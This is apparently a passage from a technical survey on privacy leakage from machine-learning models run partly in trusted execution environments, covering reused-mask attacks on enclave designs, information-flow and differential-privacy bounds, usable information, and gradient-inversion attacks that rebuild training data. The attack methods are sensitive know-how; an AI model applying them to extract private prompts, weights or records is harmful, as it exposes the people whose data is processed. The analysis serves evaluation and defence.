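The team measured speed on real hardware but ran the attacks on simulations. They modelled their target on TransLinkGuard, a published design, and gave it a list of ten masks. They argue that such a design needs a list of this kind to serve a large language model at a useful speed. The attacker must also be able to choose what the enclave masks, whereas the attackers against ArrowCloak only had to watch.

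The same shortcut undermined SOTER's protection against tampering. SOTER's enclave hides test inputs with known answers among the real data to catch a GPU that returns false results. Because it builds these tests from ten stored inputs, an attacker can learn to recognise the tests, answer them correctly and alter the other results.

Lengthening the list of masks only slows the attack in proportion to the list's length. Combining a random subset of the masks each time requires the attacker to collect more samples, but the attack still succeeds. The failed assumption was that new random combinations of masks are as good as new random masks.

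### Testing a defence against an attacker who has read about it

Zhou and colleagues proposed a defence that mixes private columns with one another, and rows too. It reduced Collapse's relative score to 1.00 on average, with about the same overhead as ArrowCloak. But they tested it only against Collapse, without adapting the attack to the new defence, and they do not claim that the defence is secure in general. Wang and colleagues were in a similar position in 2025, when ArrowCloak had stopped the attack that inspired it.

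The new defence's average also combines scores from 0.78 to 1.31. A score below 1.00 means that the disguised weights misled the attack. This is not extra protection, because an attacker who noticed could discard those weights and start from the public model instead. Counting every score below 1.00 as 1.00 would raise the average.

Other developers continue to propose new disguises. Wang, Guan and colleagues argue in *SLIM* that existing disguises are either slow or insecure, and they propose another. A useful test of any such scheme would start with an adaptive attack, which the evaluator designs after studying how the defence works.

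An evaluator can also look for weak points before anyone has a complete attack, for example by assuming the attacker knows one secret and checking what else they could then recover. An attacker who knew ArrowCloak's *v* could remove it from every column and then use something close to ArrowMatch. The whole defence therefore depended on hiding that one direction, and an evaluator would next have tried to estimate it.

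A simple check for masked data is to collect many masks and count how many dimensions they span. Truly random masks will span the whole space once enough are collected, while masks drawn from a list of ten will span at most ten dimensions. A developer could discover this limit in minutes.

TEESlice has a sounder basis than designs that disguise the weights, because the weights it exposes are already public and an attacker gains nothing by recovering them. But it also masks the data it sends to the GPU, and Zhang and colleagues allow the enclave or the developer to prepare those masks in advance. This is safe if the enclave uses each mask only once. A developer who saved memory by storing a few masks and combining them to make new ones would give the host a way to read the intermediate values, including those that the private slices produce.

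## What can privacy theory bound that attacks cannot?

Unlike a failed attack, a proof from privacy theory can establish an upper limit on what any attacker of a stated kind can learn, even with methods nobody has invented yet. This limit, called a leakage bound, applies only to the observations that the proof includes, and some bounds are so loose that they would permit a complete leak.

### Masks that reveal nothing

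Perfect secrecy is the strongest guarantee. It means that whatever the attacker observes was equally likely under every possible secret. Tramèr and Boneh (2018), in *Slalom*, build on this idea when they mask the data that an enclave sends to an ordinary GPU. The enclave does the arithmetic modulo a number *q*, so that values wrap around like the hours on a clock. For data *x* and a random mask *r*, the GPU receives

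*x* + *r* mod *q*

Suppose *q* is 10 and the GPU sees a 7. The data could be 3 with a mask of 4, or 9 with a mask of 8. Exactly one mask produces a 7 for each possible *x*, and if the enclave chooses masks uniformly, each has a probability of 1/10. In general,

Pr(GPU sees *c* | data is *x*) = 1/*q*

for every *c* and every *x*. The GPU's owner can guess *x* no better after seeing *c* than before, even with unlimited computing power.

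Without the wrapping, a masked value could reveal something about *x*. If the enclave added an ordinary number between 0 and 100 and the GPU saw 130, the GPU's owner would know that *x* was at least 30. Slalom therefore converts inputs and weights to whole numbers and works modulo a prime just below 2²⁴. The rounding reduced the accuracy of image classifiers by no more than half a percentage point, but it can disturb a language model more. *SpliTEE* adapted Slalom's masking to a language model, with 8-bit rounding, and none of 100 replies matched the original model's word for word, though they were 93% similar in meaning on average.

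Slalom also has a proof that bounds the chance of undetected tampering. The enclave checks the GPU's multiplications with secret random numbers. For a 50-layer model, the GPU has less than 1 chance in 22 billion of getting any wrong answer accepted. Nobody could establish such a small probability by running test attacks.

### Reused and pseudorandom masks

Perfect secrecy requires a fresh mask every time. If the enclave uses the same mask for two inputs, the host can subtract one masked value from the other:

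(*x*₁ + *r*) − (*x*₂ + *r*) = *x*₁ − *x*₂ mod *q*

A host that submitted *x*₁ itself can then calculate *x*₂ exactly. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* showed that mixing new masks from a short stored list also fails, because the mixtures are not independent of one another.

Fresh masks take up a lot of storage. To classify one image, the layers of VGG-16 take in about 9.1 million numbers and produce 13.6 million. The enclave needs a mask for each number that goes in and a correction for each that comes out. Slalom stores the encrypted corrections outside the enclave and uses each only once.

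Slalom saves space by using AES, a standard cipher, to generate the masks from a short secret seed. These masks are pseudorandom, meaning they look random but are determined by the seed. A 128-bit seed, for example, can produce at most 2¹²⁸ different series of masks, far fewer than the number of possible series. The secrecy is therefore no longer perfect, because an attacker with unlimited computing power could try every seed and rule out most inputs.

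Tramèr and Boneh prove a slightly weaker guarantee in two steps. They first imagine replacing the pseudorandom masks with truly random ones, which would make the GPU's view the same for any two inputs. They then argue that a program able to tell two inputs apart in the real system could also tell the cipher's output from random numbers, which cryptographers believe no practical program can do. The guarantee therefore covers attackers with realistic computing power, as long as the cipher remains secure.

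The proof treats the enclave as a trusted party that reveals nothing else. It does not cover the weights or side channels. Tramèr and Boneh considered side channels a minor concern because a standard neural network performs the same operations for every input. But in the same year, Grover and colleagues read predicted classes from the memory accesses of a common ReLU implementation. Perfectly masking the data sent to a GPU would not have prevented this leak.

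### Counting what an attacker can observe

Most systems have to reveal something, such as a label or the length of a reply. Quantitative information flow is a branch of computer security that measures how much such observations help an attacker. It treats the system as a channel that takes in a secret *x* and outputs an observation *y* with probability *p*(*y*|*x*).

Braun, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi (2009), in *Quantitative Notions of Leakage for One-try Attacks*, consider an attacker who gets a single guess at the secret. Let π(*x*) be the probability of each secret before the attacker observes anything. The best guess is then the likeliest secret, which is right with probability

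*V* = max π(*x*)

After seeing *y*, the attacker chooses the secret that is now likeliest. Averaged over all observations, the chance of being right is

*V*′ = Σ max π(*x*)*p*(*y*|*x*)

where the sum runs over the observations *y* and the maximum is over the secrets *x*. Min-entropy leakage is log₂(*V*′/*V*). One bit of leakage means that the attacker's chance of guessing correctly has doubled.

An older measure, Shannon's mutual information, gives the average number of bits an observation reveals, but it can be misleading about a single guess. Braun and colleagues describe two channels that each raise the chance of guessing one of three equally likely secrets from 1/3 to 2/3, yet by Shannon's measure one has twice the capacity of the other.

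The bound on min-entropy leakage takes only two steps. Since π(*x*) is never larger than *V*,

*V*′ ≤ *V* × Σ max *p*(*y*|*x*)

In a deterministic system, a given secret always produces the same observation, so *p*(*y*|*x*) is either 0 or 1. Each possible observation therefore adds 1 to the sum. If there are *N* possible observations, *V*′ is at most *N* times *V*, and the system leaks at most log₂ *N* bits.

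An evaluator can use this bound just by counting the possible observations, without knowing the attacker's method or how likely each secret is. *Model Counting Modulo Theories* (2015) proves the same limit for Shannon's measure and treats leakage analysis as counting a program's possible outputs. The count must include everything the attacker can see, so a program that returns one of two answers at one of 50 distinguishable times has up to 100 possible observations.

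### A class label and a hundred neurons

A classifier that returns one of ten labels leaks at most log₂ 10, or 3.32, bits per query. If the secret is one of a million equally likely values, one label can raise the attacker's chance of guessing it from 1 in a million to at most 1 in 100,000. Six queries can return a million different sequences of labels, so the bound no longer rules out that the attacker can identify the secret with certainty.

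How much protection a limit of 3.32 bits per label gives depends on the secret. An attacker who collects 500 labels learns at most 1,661 bits, while a million 32-bit weights take up 32 million bits. An attacker who knew nothing else about the weights could not recover them exactly from so few labels, but could still train a useful copy, especially by starting from a public model. Membership in the training data is a yes-or-no secret, so a single label could in principle reveal it completely. The bound is therefore consistent with the one-query membership attack by Peng and colleagues.

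The bound doesn't rule out the attack in which Jo and colleagues observed which of 100 neurons were active. Each reading has two possible values, so 100 readings can carry up to 100 bits, and identifying a token from a vocabulary of 32,000 takes only about 15 bits. The calculation doesn't prove that the attack works, since many patterns of activity might never occur, or the neurons might all respond to the same feature of the text. It took an experiment to show that the neurons reveal the tokens.

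If the attacker could read only ten neurons, the limit would be 10 bits. With every token equally likely, the chance of guessing one would rise from 1 in 32,000 to at most 1,024 in 32,000, or about 3%. But if a language model can already guess the next token correctly 10% of the time, a leak of 3.32 bits could be enough to make the guess certain.

The bound can also make a leak look much worse than it is. *Quantifying Information Leak Vulnerabilities* (2010) gives the example of a program that checks a guess against a random 64-bit password. The program has two possible answers, so it can leak at most 1 bit. By Shannon's measure, it leaks only about 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ bits on average, because the answer is almost always that the guess is wrong. Its min-entropy leakage is a full bit, but that only doubles an attacker's chance of guessing the password in one try, from 1 in 2⁶⁴ to 1 in 2⁶³.

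Bounds for repeated observations can be looser still. In an example from *On the Compositionality of Quantitative Information Flow* (2016), ten channels in parallel leaked 0.13 bits, while an existing bound allowed 4.11. The leak multiplied the attacker's chance of a correct guess by about 1.1, but the bound allowed a factor of about 17. The paper's method lowered the bound to 0.74 bits by setting aside unlikely secrets.

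Counting the possible observations is most useful when a designer can choose how many there are. If a service pads every reply to one of eight lengths, each length reveals at most 3 bits. Over a 20-reply conversation, the limit is 60 bits, which might be enough to identify the topic.

Cryptographers have studied the same accumulation in timing attacks on secret keys. A common defence, called blinding, randomises each message before the computer processes it. Backes and Köpf (2008), in *Formally Bounding the Side-Channel Leakage in Unknown-Message Attacks*, found that blinding slows the leak but that the attacker eventually learns everything. Köpf and Smith (2010), in *Vulnerability bounds and leakage resilience of blinded cryptography under timing attacks*, proved tighter limits on how much these timings can help an attacker guess the key. An operator could use such a limit to decide when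 to replace a key, but a patient whose diagnosis leaks can't replace it.

### Differential privacy and membership

Differential privacy limits leakage by adding randomness to what a system releases. In training, the usual method caps the size of each record's gradient and adds noise to their sum, so no single record has much effect on the finished model.

The definition compares two data sets, *D* and *D*′, that differ in one record. Let *M* be the training algorithm and *E* any set of models it might produce. In the form used by Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, the algorithm is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

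Pr(*M*(*D*) is in *E*) ≤ *e*^ε × Pr(*M*(*D*′) is in *E*) + δ

for every such pair of data sets and every *E*. A smaller ε gives stronger protection. The other number, δ, is an allowance for rare failures, and developers normally make it very small.

The definition leads directly to a limit on membership inference. Suppose that *D* contains Anna's record and *D*′ has somebody else's in its place. Let *E* be all the models that would make the attacker say that Anna was in the training data. The probability on the left is then the attack's true-positive rate (TPR), and the one on the right is its false-positive rate (FPR), so

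TPR ≤ *e*^ε × FPR + δ

The same argument works for the models that make the attacker say "non-member". It gives

1 − FPR ≤ *e*^ε × (1 − TPR) + δ

Adding the two inequalities and rearranging them limits the attacker's balanced accuracy, which is the average of their success on members and on non-members, to

(*e*^ε + δ)/(1 + *e*^ε)

With δ = 0, this limit is *e*^ε/(1 + *e*^ε), or 73% when ε is 1. The table gives the limits for other values of ε, again with δ = 0.

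| ε | Highest possible balanced accuracy | Most members found at a false-positive rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 0.11% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.27% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 0.74% |
| 4 | 98.2% | 5.5% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 99.97% |

These limits hold even if the attacker has the model's weights, knows every other training record and has unlimited computing power. No test could cover all such attackers. The limits also apply to the rare confident identifications that don't show up in average accuracy. Training with ε = 4, for instance, would have ruled out LiRA's result of 8.4% on CIFAR-10.

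In the earlier hospital example, the selective attack found 84 members and wrongly flagged 99 other people. With ε = 1, an attacker who wrongly flagged as many people would find at most three members on average.

At ε = 8, the proof does not rule out an almost perfect attack, but such an attack may not exist. The definition has to hold for the most unusual record in the most unfavourable data set, and real records may be much safer. An evaluator has to run attacks to find out how much safer they are.

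The proof also depends on the developer implementing the algorithm correctly, keeping the noise secret and counting every release. Each additional model trained on the same records weakens the privacy guarantee. In the simplest accounting, two models with ε = 1 give a combined ε of 2.

### How much a model helps reconstruction

Differential privacy also limits how well an attacker can rebuild a training record from a model. Balle and colleagues assume an attacker who knows every other record in the training set. They compare the attack with the best guess that ignores the model. Let κ be the chance that this guess is close enough to the missing record to count as a success. With δ = 0,

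chance of successful reconstruction ≤ *e*^ε × κ

To see why, suppose the developer replaced the target's record with an unrelated one before training. The attack's output would then have no connection to the target, so the attack could succeed with probability at most κ. Differential privacy ensures that using the real record multiplies this probability by at most *e*^ε. Balle and colleagues prove a similar result for Rényi differential privacy, a variant that suits Gaussian noise.

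A value of ε too high to limit membership inference can still prevent reconstruction. At ε = 8, an attacker might recover a random four-digit code 30% of the time, but a random ten-digit account number only once in about 3.4 million attempts. The limit is weaker for data that are easy to guess. If a typical chest scan is close enough to count as a reconstruction for half of all patients, the limit on the attacker's success rate is above 100% even at ε = 1.

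*ATTAXONOMY* (2024), which relates formal guarantees to practical attackers, warns that these limits may not be informative by themselves because they depend heavily on the data and on how the evaluator scores a reconstruction. An evaluator should therefore report the limit together with κ, which plays the same role as the guess at a typical scan in the reconstruction tests.

### Limits on inverting noisy values

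A guarantee for training data doesn't protect the intermediate values that a partially shielded model exposes during inference. *Bounding the Invertibility of Privacy-preserving Instance Encoding using Fisher Information* (Maeng, Guo and colleagues, 2023) addresses this case by bounding how accurately anyone could rebuild an input from a noisy encoding of it.

Suppose an enclave runs its layers *f* on an image *x*, adds Gaussian noise with variance σ², and sends out

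*h* = *f*(*x*) + noise

Fisher information measures how much the distribution of *h* changes when *x* changes slightly. Here it is the matrix

*J*ᵀ*J*/σ²

where *J* records how strongly each output of *f* responds to each pixel. Let *F* be the average of the entries on this matrix's diagonal. A classical result, the Cramér-Rao bound, then implies that

average squared error per pixel ≥ 1/*F*

for any unbiased attacker, meaning one whose guesses would average out to the true image over many repetitions of the noise. More noise raises the minimum error, and so does a layer that responds less to its input.

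Real attackers are rarely unbiased. An attack that searches only among realistic images pulls every guess towards them, and it can beat this limit. Maeng and colleagues therefore also use a version that allows for prior knowledge:

average squared error per pixel ≥ 1/(*F* + *P*)

Here *F* is an average over all the inputs the attacker might face, and *P* measures how much the attacker knows about them in advance. For example, suppose a pixel's brightness follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.25, and the enclave exposes it with noise of the same standard deviation. *F* and *P* are then both 16, so the average squared error is at least 1/32. The attacker's typical error is therefore at least about 0.18, compared with 0.25 if the attacker always guessed the average brightness.

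This bound covers attackers with any decoder or image generator, provided *P* reflects what they know. Estimating *P* for real photographs is difficult, and an estimate that is too low would overstate the protection. Squared error is also the basis of PSNR and shares its weaknesses. With text, an attacker only needs to get closer to the right token than to any other.

If the enclave adds no noise, *F* becomes infinite and the bound falls to zero. The proof therefore gives no reason to think that depth alone protects an input, which is consistent with attacks that recover prompts from the deep layers of language models.

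### The unit of protection

Every differential-privacy guarantee has a unit, which is what may differ between the datasets *D* and *D*′. In training, the unit is usually a record, and one person may have several. If a hospital trains on ten scans of the same patient with ε = 0.5 for each scan, the guarantee for the patient weakens to ε = 5, and the factor *e*^ε grows from 1.6 to 148.

The guarantee also covers only what leaves the system after the noise is added. In federated learning, a server may collect a gradient from each hospital, add noise to the total and release the updated model. This protects the training records from people who receive the model, but the server receives the raw gradients, and its operator may be able to rebuild a scan from them. A smaller ε would not prevent this, because the noise is added after the server has the gradients.

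An enclave on the server can close this gap by hiding the raw gradients until it has added the noise. The hospitals could instead add noise before sending anything, but the same protection would then usually require more total noise, which would make the model less accurate. Neither method protects a scan that a hospital later submits for diagnosis.

*SpliTEE* applies differential privacy to prompts and shows that the guarantee depends heavily on how privacy loss is counted. Its enclave adds Gaussian noise to the values it sends to the GPU, then subtracts the noise's effect from the results. The guarantee is defined for a single token. Under *SpliTEE*'s definition, ε = 1 means that telling two possible tokens apart is at least as hard as distinguishing two bell curves whose centres are one standard deviation apart, so an attacker's balanced accuracy is at most 69%.

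Over a prompt of *n* tokens, the parameter grows to √*n* × ε. For 100 tokens and ε = 1 it is 10, which would let an attacker distinguish two prompts with more than 99.999% accuracy. This covers only one of the operations that the enclave sends to the GPU. The tested version of Llama has 169 of them and repeats them for every token it generates. *SpliTEE* acknowledges that a precise guarantee would count them all, but leaves the others out because the noise needed would be overwhelming. Under the paper's rule for combining operations, counting each of the 169 once would multiply the parameter by about 13.

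Adding more noise also causes small errors when the noise is subtracted, because computers store decimals with limited precision. When the team set ε to 1/√*n* for each token, which gives a whole prompt a parameter of 1 for a single operation, only 10% of the replies matched the original model's exactly, though most of the meaning survived.

*SpliTEE*'s case for privacy therefore rests mainly on its attack. The team trained a decoder on 1,800 prompts, including the right kind of noise, and tested it on 500 others. At ε = 1, the reconstructions shared no more tokens with the originals than unrelated prompts did. The attack still failed at ε = 1,000, where the formal guarantee is meaningless, but succeeded at 2,500. These results are encouraging, but a stronger attack might still succeed. The decoder used at most three kinds of exposed value, all from the model's first layer, and an attacker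 who combined values from every layer would have more information.

### One definition and many attacks

No single formal definition of privacy covers every attack. A classifier trained with differential privacy may still be easy to copy, because the guarantee protects training records, not the model's weights. The classifier may also reveal that a hospital treats mostly cancer patients, since replacing one patient hardly changes that fact. It may even help someone infer an illness in a person whose data it never used, by revealing which symptoms occur together.

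In *Let the Privacy Games Begin!*, Salem, Cherubin and colleagues (2022) describe different attacks as games with the same parts: how the data is chosen, what the attacker knows and sees, and what counts as a win. The membership game by Yeom and colleagues is one example. Researchers can then try to prove that an attacker who succeeds in one game would also succeed in another.

An attacker who can reliably rebuild a training record from a model can also test whether a candidate record was in the training data, by running the reconstruction and checking for a match. If the record is hard to guess, a match would rarely happen by chance. A limit on membership inference therefore also limits this kind of reconstruction. The reverse doesn't hold, because an attacker might learn that Anna's record was in the training data without learning what it contained.

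The game also makes the attacker's assumed knowledge explicit. The reconstruction game in *ATTAXONOMY* gives the attacker the released result, every record except the target's, a description of the algorithm and any other background information. Few real attackers know this much, so a bound for this attacker is safe to rely on but may lead a developer to add more noise than the actual threat requires.

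Quantitative information flow has its own answer to the objection. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) describes the "miracle" theorem, which shows that a channel's maximum min-entropy leakage also limits its leakage under any other rule for scoring the attacker's guesses. A ten-class label can therefore multiply an attacker's expected score by at most ten, whether the evaluator counts exact matches, gives credit for near misses or allows several guesses.

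However, both replies hold only if the attacker sees no more than the proof assumes. Slalom defines input privacy as a game in which the attacker watches the data sent to the GPU and tries to tell which of two inputs the enclave is processing. If the attacker can also watch the enclave's memory accesses, the game changes, and the proof about masks no longer shows whether the attacker can win.

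## How can leakage be measured against attackers with limited power?

Usable information, also called V-information, measures how much an observation helps a chosen family of attackers predict a secret. Unlike older measures of information, it accounts for the limited computing power of real attackers. Researchers have used it to compare how much the layers of a neural network leak, and have proposed it as a theoretical basis for privacy in trusted execution environments. Its main weakness is that it gives no limit on what attackers outside the chosen family can learn.

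### Information that nobody can extract

Shannon's mutual information measures what an observation reveals to someone with unlimited computing power. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, illustrate this with an army that intercepts an opponent's encrypted messages. By Shannon's measure, the messages contain a lot of information about the opponent's plans, because anyone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them, but an army that can't break the cipher learns almost nothing from them.

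Shannon's measure also obeys a rule called the data processing inequality. If *t* is any calculation on an observation *X*, and *Y* is the secret, then

*I*(*t*(*X*); *Y*) ≤ *I*(*X*; *Y*)

According to *Data Checklist* (2024), processing creates no new information but can make existing information more usable. Decryption, for example, is a calculation, so a decrypted message is no more informative than the encrypted one, even though a reader can use only the decrypted version.

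A neural network's layers can make information about the input easier to extract, which is probably why Origami's decoder could rebuild images from layer 4 but not from layer 3. In a language model, the exact hidden states at any depth determine the whole prompt, so every layer would score the same on Shannon's measure. That score is correct for an unlimited attacker but doesn't help a developer decide which layers to shield.

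### The best attack in a family

Suppose an attacker assigns a probability to each possible value of the secret. The attacker's log-loss is −log₂ of the probability assigned to the true value. The loss is 0 bits when that probability is 100% and 1 bit when it is 50%, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

Let *V* be the set of attacks that the evaluator wants to consider. The usable information that *X* gives about *Y* is

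*I*ᵥ(*X* → *Y*) = *H*ᵥ(*Y*) − *H*ᵥ(*Y*|*X*)

where *H*ᵥ(*Y*) is the lowest average log-loss that any attack in *V* can achieve without the observation, and *H*ᵥ(*Y*|*X*) is the lowest with it.

For a secret that is equally likely to be yes or no, the best log-loss without an observation is 1 bit. If the best attacker always assigns probability 0.9 to the correct answer after seeing the observation, the log-loss is −log₂ 0.9, or about 0.152 bits. The usable information is the difference, 1 − 0.152 = 0.848 bits.

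That attacker always favours the right answer. An attacker who is 90% confident and right 90% of the time has an average log-loss of

0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 = 0.469

which leaves 0.531 bits. If the same attacker claimed to be 99% confident, the result would fall to 0.323 bits, even though the guesses were just as accurate. An evaluator who uses overconfident attacks will therefore understate the leak.

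Xu and colleagues require every family to include attacks that ignore the observation, so usable information is never negative. If *V* contains every possible attack, usable information equals Shannon's mutual information. For a yes-or-no secret, adding attacks to *V* can only raise the result if the attacks already in *V* can output the true odds, so a measurement with a small family is then a lower bound for any larger family that contains it.

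*Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes a version of the measure for single records, which can be negative if the observation misleads the attacker. In the example with 90% confidence, each correct guess contributes 0.848 bits and each wrong one −2.32. Evaluators should look at these individual values as well as the average, because an average of 0.01 bits could mean that every record leaks slightly or that one record in a hundred leaks completely.

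Usable information is also easier to estimate than Shannon's measure, which is hard to estimate for high-dimensional data such as gradients. Xu and colleagues proved an upper bound on the estimation error. If the family *V* isn't too complex, this bound typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n* for *n* samples, so four times as many samples would halve it. The proof assumes that the evaluator finds the attack in *V* that best fits the samples, which training a neural network does not guarantee.

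### Measuring what gradients reveal

In their 2021 study of gradients, Mo and colleagues used this approach to compare the layers of models trained by federated learning. The attacker sees the gradients from one or more layers and tries to recover either a private attribute of the people in the data or the data itself.

The definition applies almost directly to attributes. The attacker computes gradients on their own data, some with the attribute and some without, and trains a classifier to tell the two sets of gradients apart. The classifier outputs the probability needed for the log-loss. The same formula covers membership if it is treated as a binary attribute that is 1 for records in the training data and 0 for others, though the experiments did not measure membership leakage.

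The team assumed that an attacker without the gradients would assign every attribute a probability of 1/2. This is right only if half of the samples have the attribute. If 85% of them had it, an attacker who ignored the gradients and always assigned a probability of 85% would appear to extract 0.39 bits.

Reconstruction is harder to fit into the definition, because nobody can readily calculate the probability that an attacker assigns to an exact photograph. The team instead ran a gradient-matching attack many times from random starting points and counted how often the result passed a chosen SSIM threshold. They compared this with how often a random image passed. Suppose the attack passes in 20% of runs and random images pass in 1%. The usable information for that photograph is then

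log₂(0.20/0.01) = 4.3 bits

As with the chest scans, guessing a typical image would be a fairer baseline. If a typical face passed 10% of the time, the gain from the gradients would be only 1 bit. The formula also fails if no random image passes, because the result is then infinite.

This version is best read as a comparison of success rates on a logarithmic scale. Mo and colleagues warn that it is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the usable information about the photograph, although their printed formula contains a "≤" sign. How closely it approximates that information depends on the similarity score and the threshold.

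### Which layers leak most

The experiments covered three image classifiers (LeNet, AlexNet and VGG9) and one text classifier (TextClf). The image data came from CIFAR-100 and three sets of face photographs (LFW, CelebA and PubFig). The text data came from IMDB film reviews and CSI, a collection of Dutch writing.

All four models begin with convolutional layers, which extract features, and end with fully connected layers, in which every output depends on every input. The table counts the output layer as the last layer.

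| Model | Number of layers | Attribute leakage highest at | Reconstruction leakage highest at |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 5 | Layer 3 | Layers 1 and 2, for SSIM thresholds above 0.5 |
| AlexNet | 8 | Layer 6 | Middle layers |
| VGG9 | 9 | Layer 7 | Middle layers |
| TextClf | 4 | Layer 3 | Not measured |

Attribute leakage rose through the convolutional layers, peaked at the first fully connected layer and then fell. An earlier paper by the same group, *Layer-wise Characterization of Latent Information Leakage in Federated Learning* (Mo, Borovykh and colleagues, 2020), found that leakage also peaked at the first fully connected layer in other models. This was layer 4 in a different version of AlexNet and layer 1 in a model with only fully connected layers. The peak therefore seems to depend more on the type of layer than on its depth. The team attributes it to this layer combining the features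 from earlier layers into general traits, before later layers discard whatever the classifier doesn't need for its own task.

The 2021 study concludes that fully connected layers usually hold the most information about both attributes and the original data, but its evidence is much stronger for attributes. The last two layers of each image model are fully connected, and they leaked the least about the original photographs.

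Just 5% of a layer's gradients still leaked a great deal about an attribute, as did 1% from the most sensitive layers. Mixing in other data reduced leakage more than limiting the attacker to fewer gradients. Reconstruction became very difficult when the gradients were computed from about 10 times as much other data as target data, but hiding an attribute took 30 to 50 times as much.

The published attribute curves are smoothed and scaled so that every model's curve peaks at the same value. They show which layer leaks most, but not how much it leaks, which could be 0.8 bits or 0.01 bits. A developer can use the ranking to decide which layer to protect first, but can't conclude from it that a lower-ranked layer is safe to expose.

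### Gradient sensitivity

Mo and colleagues checked their results with a measure that doesn't involve an attack. For each layer, they calculated how much its gradients change when the input changes slightly. If *g* is the layer's gradient and *x* is the input, this is the size of the matrix

∂*g*/∂*x*

The idea is that if changing a photograph hardly affects the gradients, many different photographs would produce nearly the same gradients, and an attacker could not tell which was the original.

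There are several ways to reduce a matrix to a single number. The Frobenius norm ranked the first layers highest, much like an attack called iDLG, while the 1-norm ranked the middle layers highest, much like a stronger attack called Inverting Gradients. An evaluator wouldn't know which norm to trust without running the attacks, so this agreement is encouraging but weaker confirmation than it appears.

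Sensitivity also ignores random noise added to the gradients, which makes an attack harder but leaves ∂*g*/∂*x* unchanged, so the score is the same with or without the noise. The score also depends on the gradients' scale. Multiplying every gradient by 1,000 would raise it a thousandfold, but an attacker who knew the multiplier would learn nothing new. The Fisher information used to bound reconstruction from noisy values avoids both problems by dividing by the variance of the noise.

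For attributes, the team averaged the gradients of samples with the attribute, did the same for samples without it, and measured the angles between the spaces that the two averages span. The distance between the spaces was usually greatest at the first or second fully connected layer. This roughly matches the attacks, which always found the most leakage at the first fully connected layer.

### Choosing layers to shield

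These measurements could help a developer whose enclave is too small for a whole model choose which layers to shield. Mo and colleagues suggest the last convolutional layer and the first fully connected layer, which would be layers 5 and 6 of their AlexNet. That choice suits a developer who wants to hide attributes of the training data, while one worried about reconstruction would shield early or middle layers instead. DarkneTZ shielded the last layers to hide whether a given record was in the training data.

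The team did not test whether attackers could still infer attributes from the layers left outside the trusted execution environment. We can't tell from the individual scores, because an attacker can combine layers. In the reconstruction experiments, every attack that used the gradients of a single layer failed, so the team measured pairs of neighbouring layers instead. A developer who tested only single layers would have concluded that none of them leaked the photographs.

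Adding up the scores doesn't solve the problem either. Xu and colleagues note that usable information generally doesn't follow the rules for adding and subtracting Shannon information. An evaluator should therefore choose which layers to shield, give the attacker everything outside the shield, and measure the usable information in all of it together.

### How much depends on the chosen attacks

In their survey of machine learning in TEEs, Mo and colleagues argue that measuring leakage by attack success rates leads to an arms race, in which every new attack forces developers to test their protections again. They suggest usable information as a possible alternative, since it covers a family of attackers with limited computing power, but acknowledge that nobody has worked out how to define a broad and general family.

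The gradient study used narrow families. For reconstruction, *V* consisted of three published gradient-matching attacks. For attributes, it contained random forests, which are classifiers that combine many decision trees. In theory, *V* could include every program that runs in a reasonable time, but no evaluator could search such a family for its best attack. The 2020 paper acknowledges that the measure depends on the assumed attacker, so using it is in practice similar to calculating the attack's AUC. The AUC is the chance that the attack ranks a random record with the attribute above a random record without it.

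Later attacks show how much the choice of family matters. *SPEAR* (2024) describes how to recover a whole batch of inputs exactly from the gradients of one fully connected layer. These gradients form a matrix that equals

*AX*ᵀ

where the columns of *X* are the layer's inputs and *A* records how each output contributed to the error. The attacker can easily split the matrix into some pair of factors, *L* and *R*, but many pairs fit. The true factors are *LQ* and *Q*⁻¹*R* for some unknown small matrix *Q*. When the layer uses ReLU, about half of the entries in *A* are zero, so the attacker searches for the *Q* that produces those zeros. The method needs a batch no larger than the layer's dimensions. *SPEAR++* (2025) describes a version that scales better but still has this limit.

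*Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints* (Bouros and Liavas, 2026) describes an attack that doesn't require ReLU. Dividing a fully connected layer's weight gradients by its bias gradients gives combinations of the inputs whose coefficients add up to 1. With eight inputs, enough of these combinations determine a seven-dimensional space that contains all eight. For eight colour photographs of 64 by 64 pixels, the attacker then has to find 56 numbers instead of 98,304. Adding such subspace constraints to gradient matching substantially improved the reconstructions in some settings.

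The image models in the 2021 study begin with convolutional layers, so applying these methods to a later, fully connected layer would give the attacker only that layer's inputs. The attacker would still have to invert the earlier layers to recover the photograph. But *Uncovering Privacy Vulnerabilities through Analytical Gradient Inversion Attacks* (2025) reports reconstructing training samples directly from the gradients of convolutional layers. The 2021 finding that single-layer reconstruction failed applies only to the three attacks in *V*, and the ranking of layers could change if an evaluator added the new ones.

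Defences can also overfit to one type of attacker. Xu and colleagues examined methods that process personal data to hide a sensitive attribute, such as gender or age. The methods worked well against the type of attacker used in training but usually leaked more to other types. In one case, the developer had hidden the attribute from an attacker that compares each record with similar ones. A simple neural network still inferred it with an AUC of 0.857, where 0.5 is random guessing.

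In *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*, Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018) argue that a leakage measure should assume as little as possible about the adversary, because a guarantee is void if any of its assumptions is false. They also require the data processing inequality. Usable information meets neither requirement. It violates the inequality by design, so that it can reflect when processing makes a secret easier to extract. It is therefore a poor guarantee but a useful way to compare layers or defences against known attacks. It also reduces the work of keeping up with new attacks, since an evaluator can add one to *V* without rerunning the old ones.

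### How close an attack is to the best in its family

Evaluators of side channels in cryptographic devices use a closely related measure called perceived information, which is the secret's entropy minus a particular attack's log-loss on new measurements. *Interpreting Emergent Features in Deep Learning-based Side-channel Analysis* (2025) uses it to study how neural networks learn to extract secrets from power and electromagnetic signals.

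Perceived information can be low simply because the evaluator collected too few measurements to train a good attack. Masure, Cassiers and colleagues (2023), in *Information Bounds and Convergence Rates for Side-Channel Security Evaluators*, found a way to estimate how much the attack could improve. They use "learnable information" for the most that any attack in a family can extract, which is the same as usable information. Perceived information never exceeds it. They also defined training information, which is the same calculation done on the attack's own training data, and proved that it gives an upper limit on learnable information if training finds the best fit to those data. Perceived information and training information converge as the number of measurements grows.

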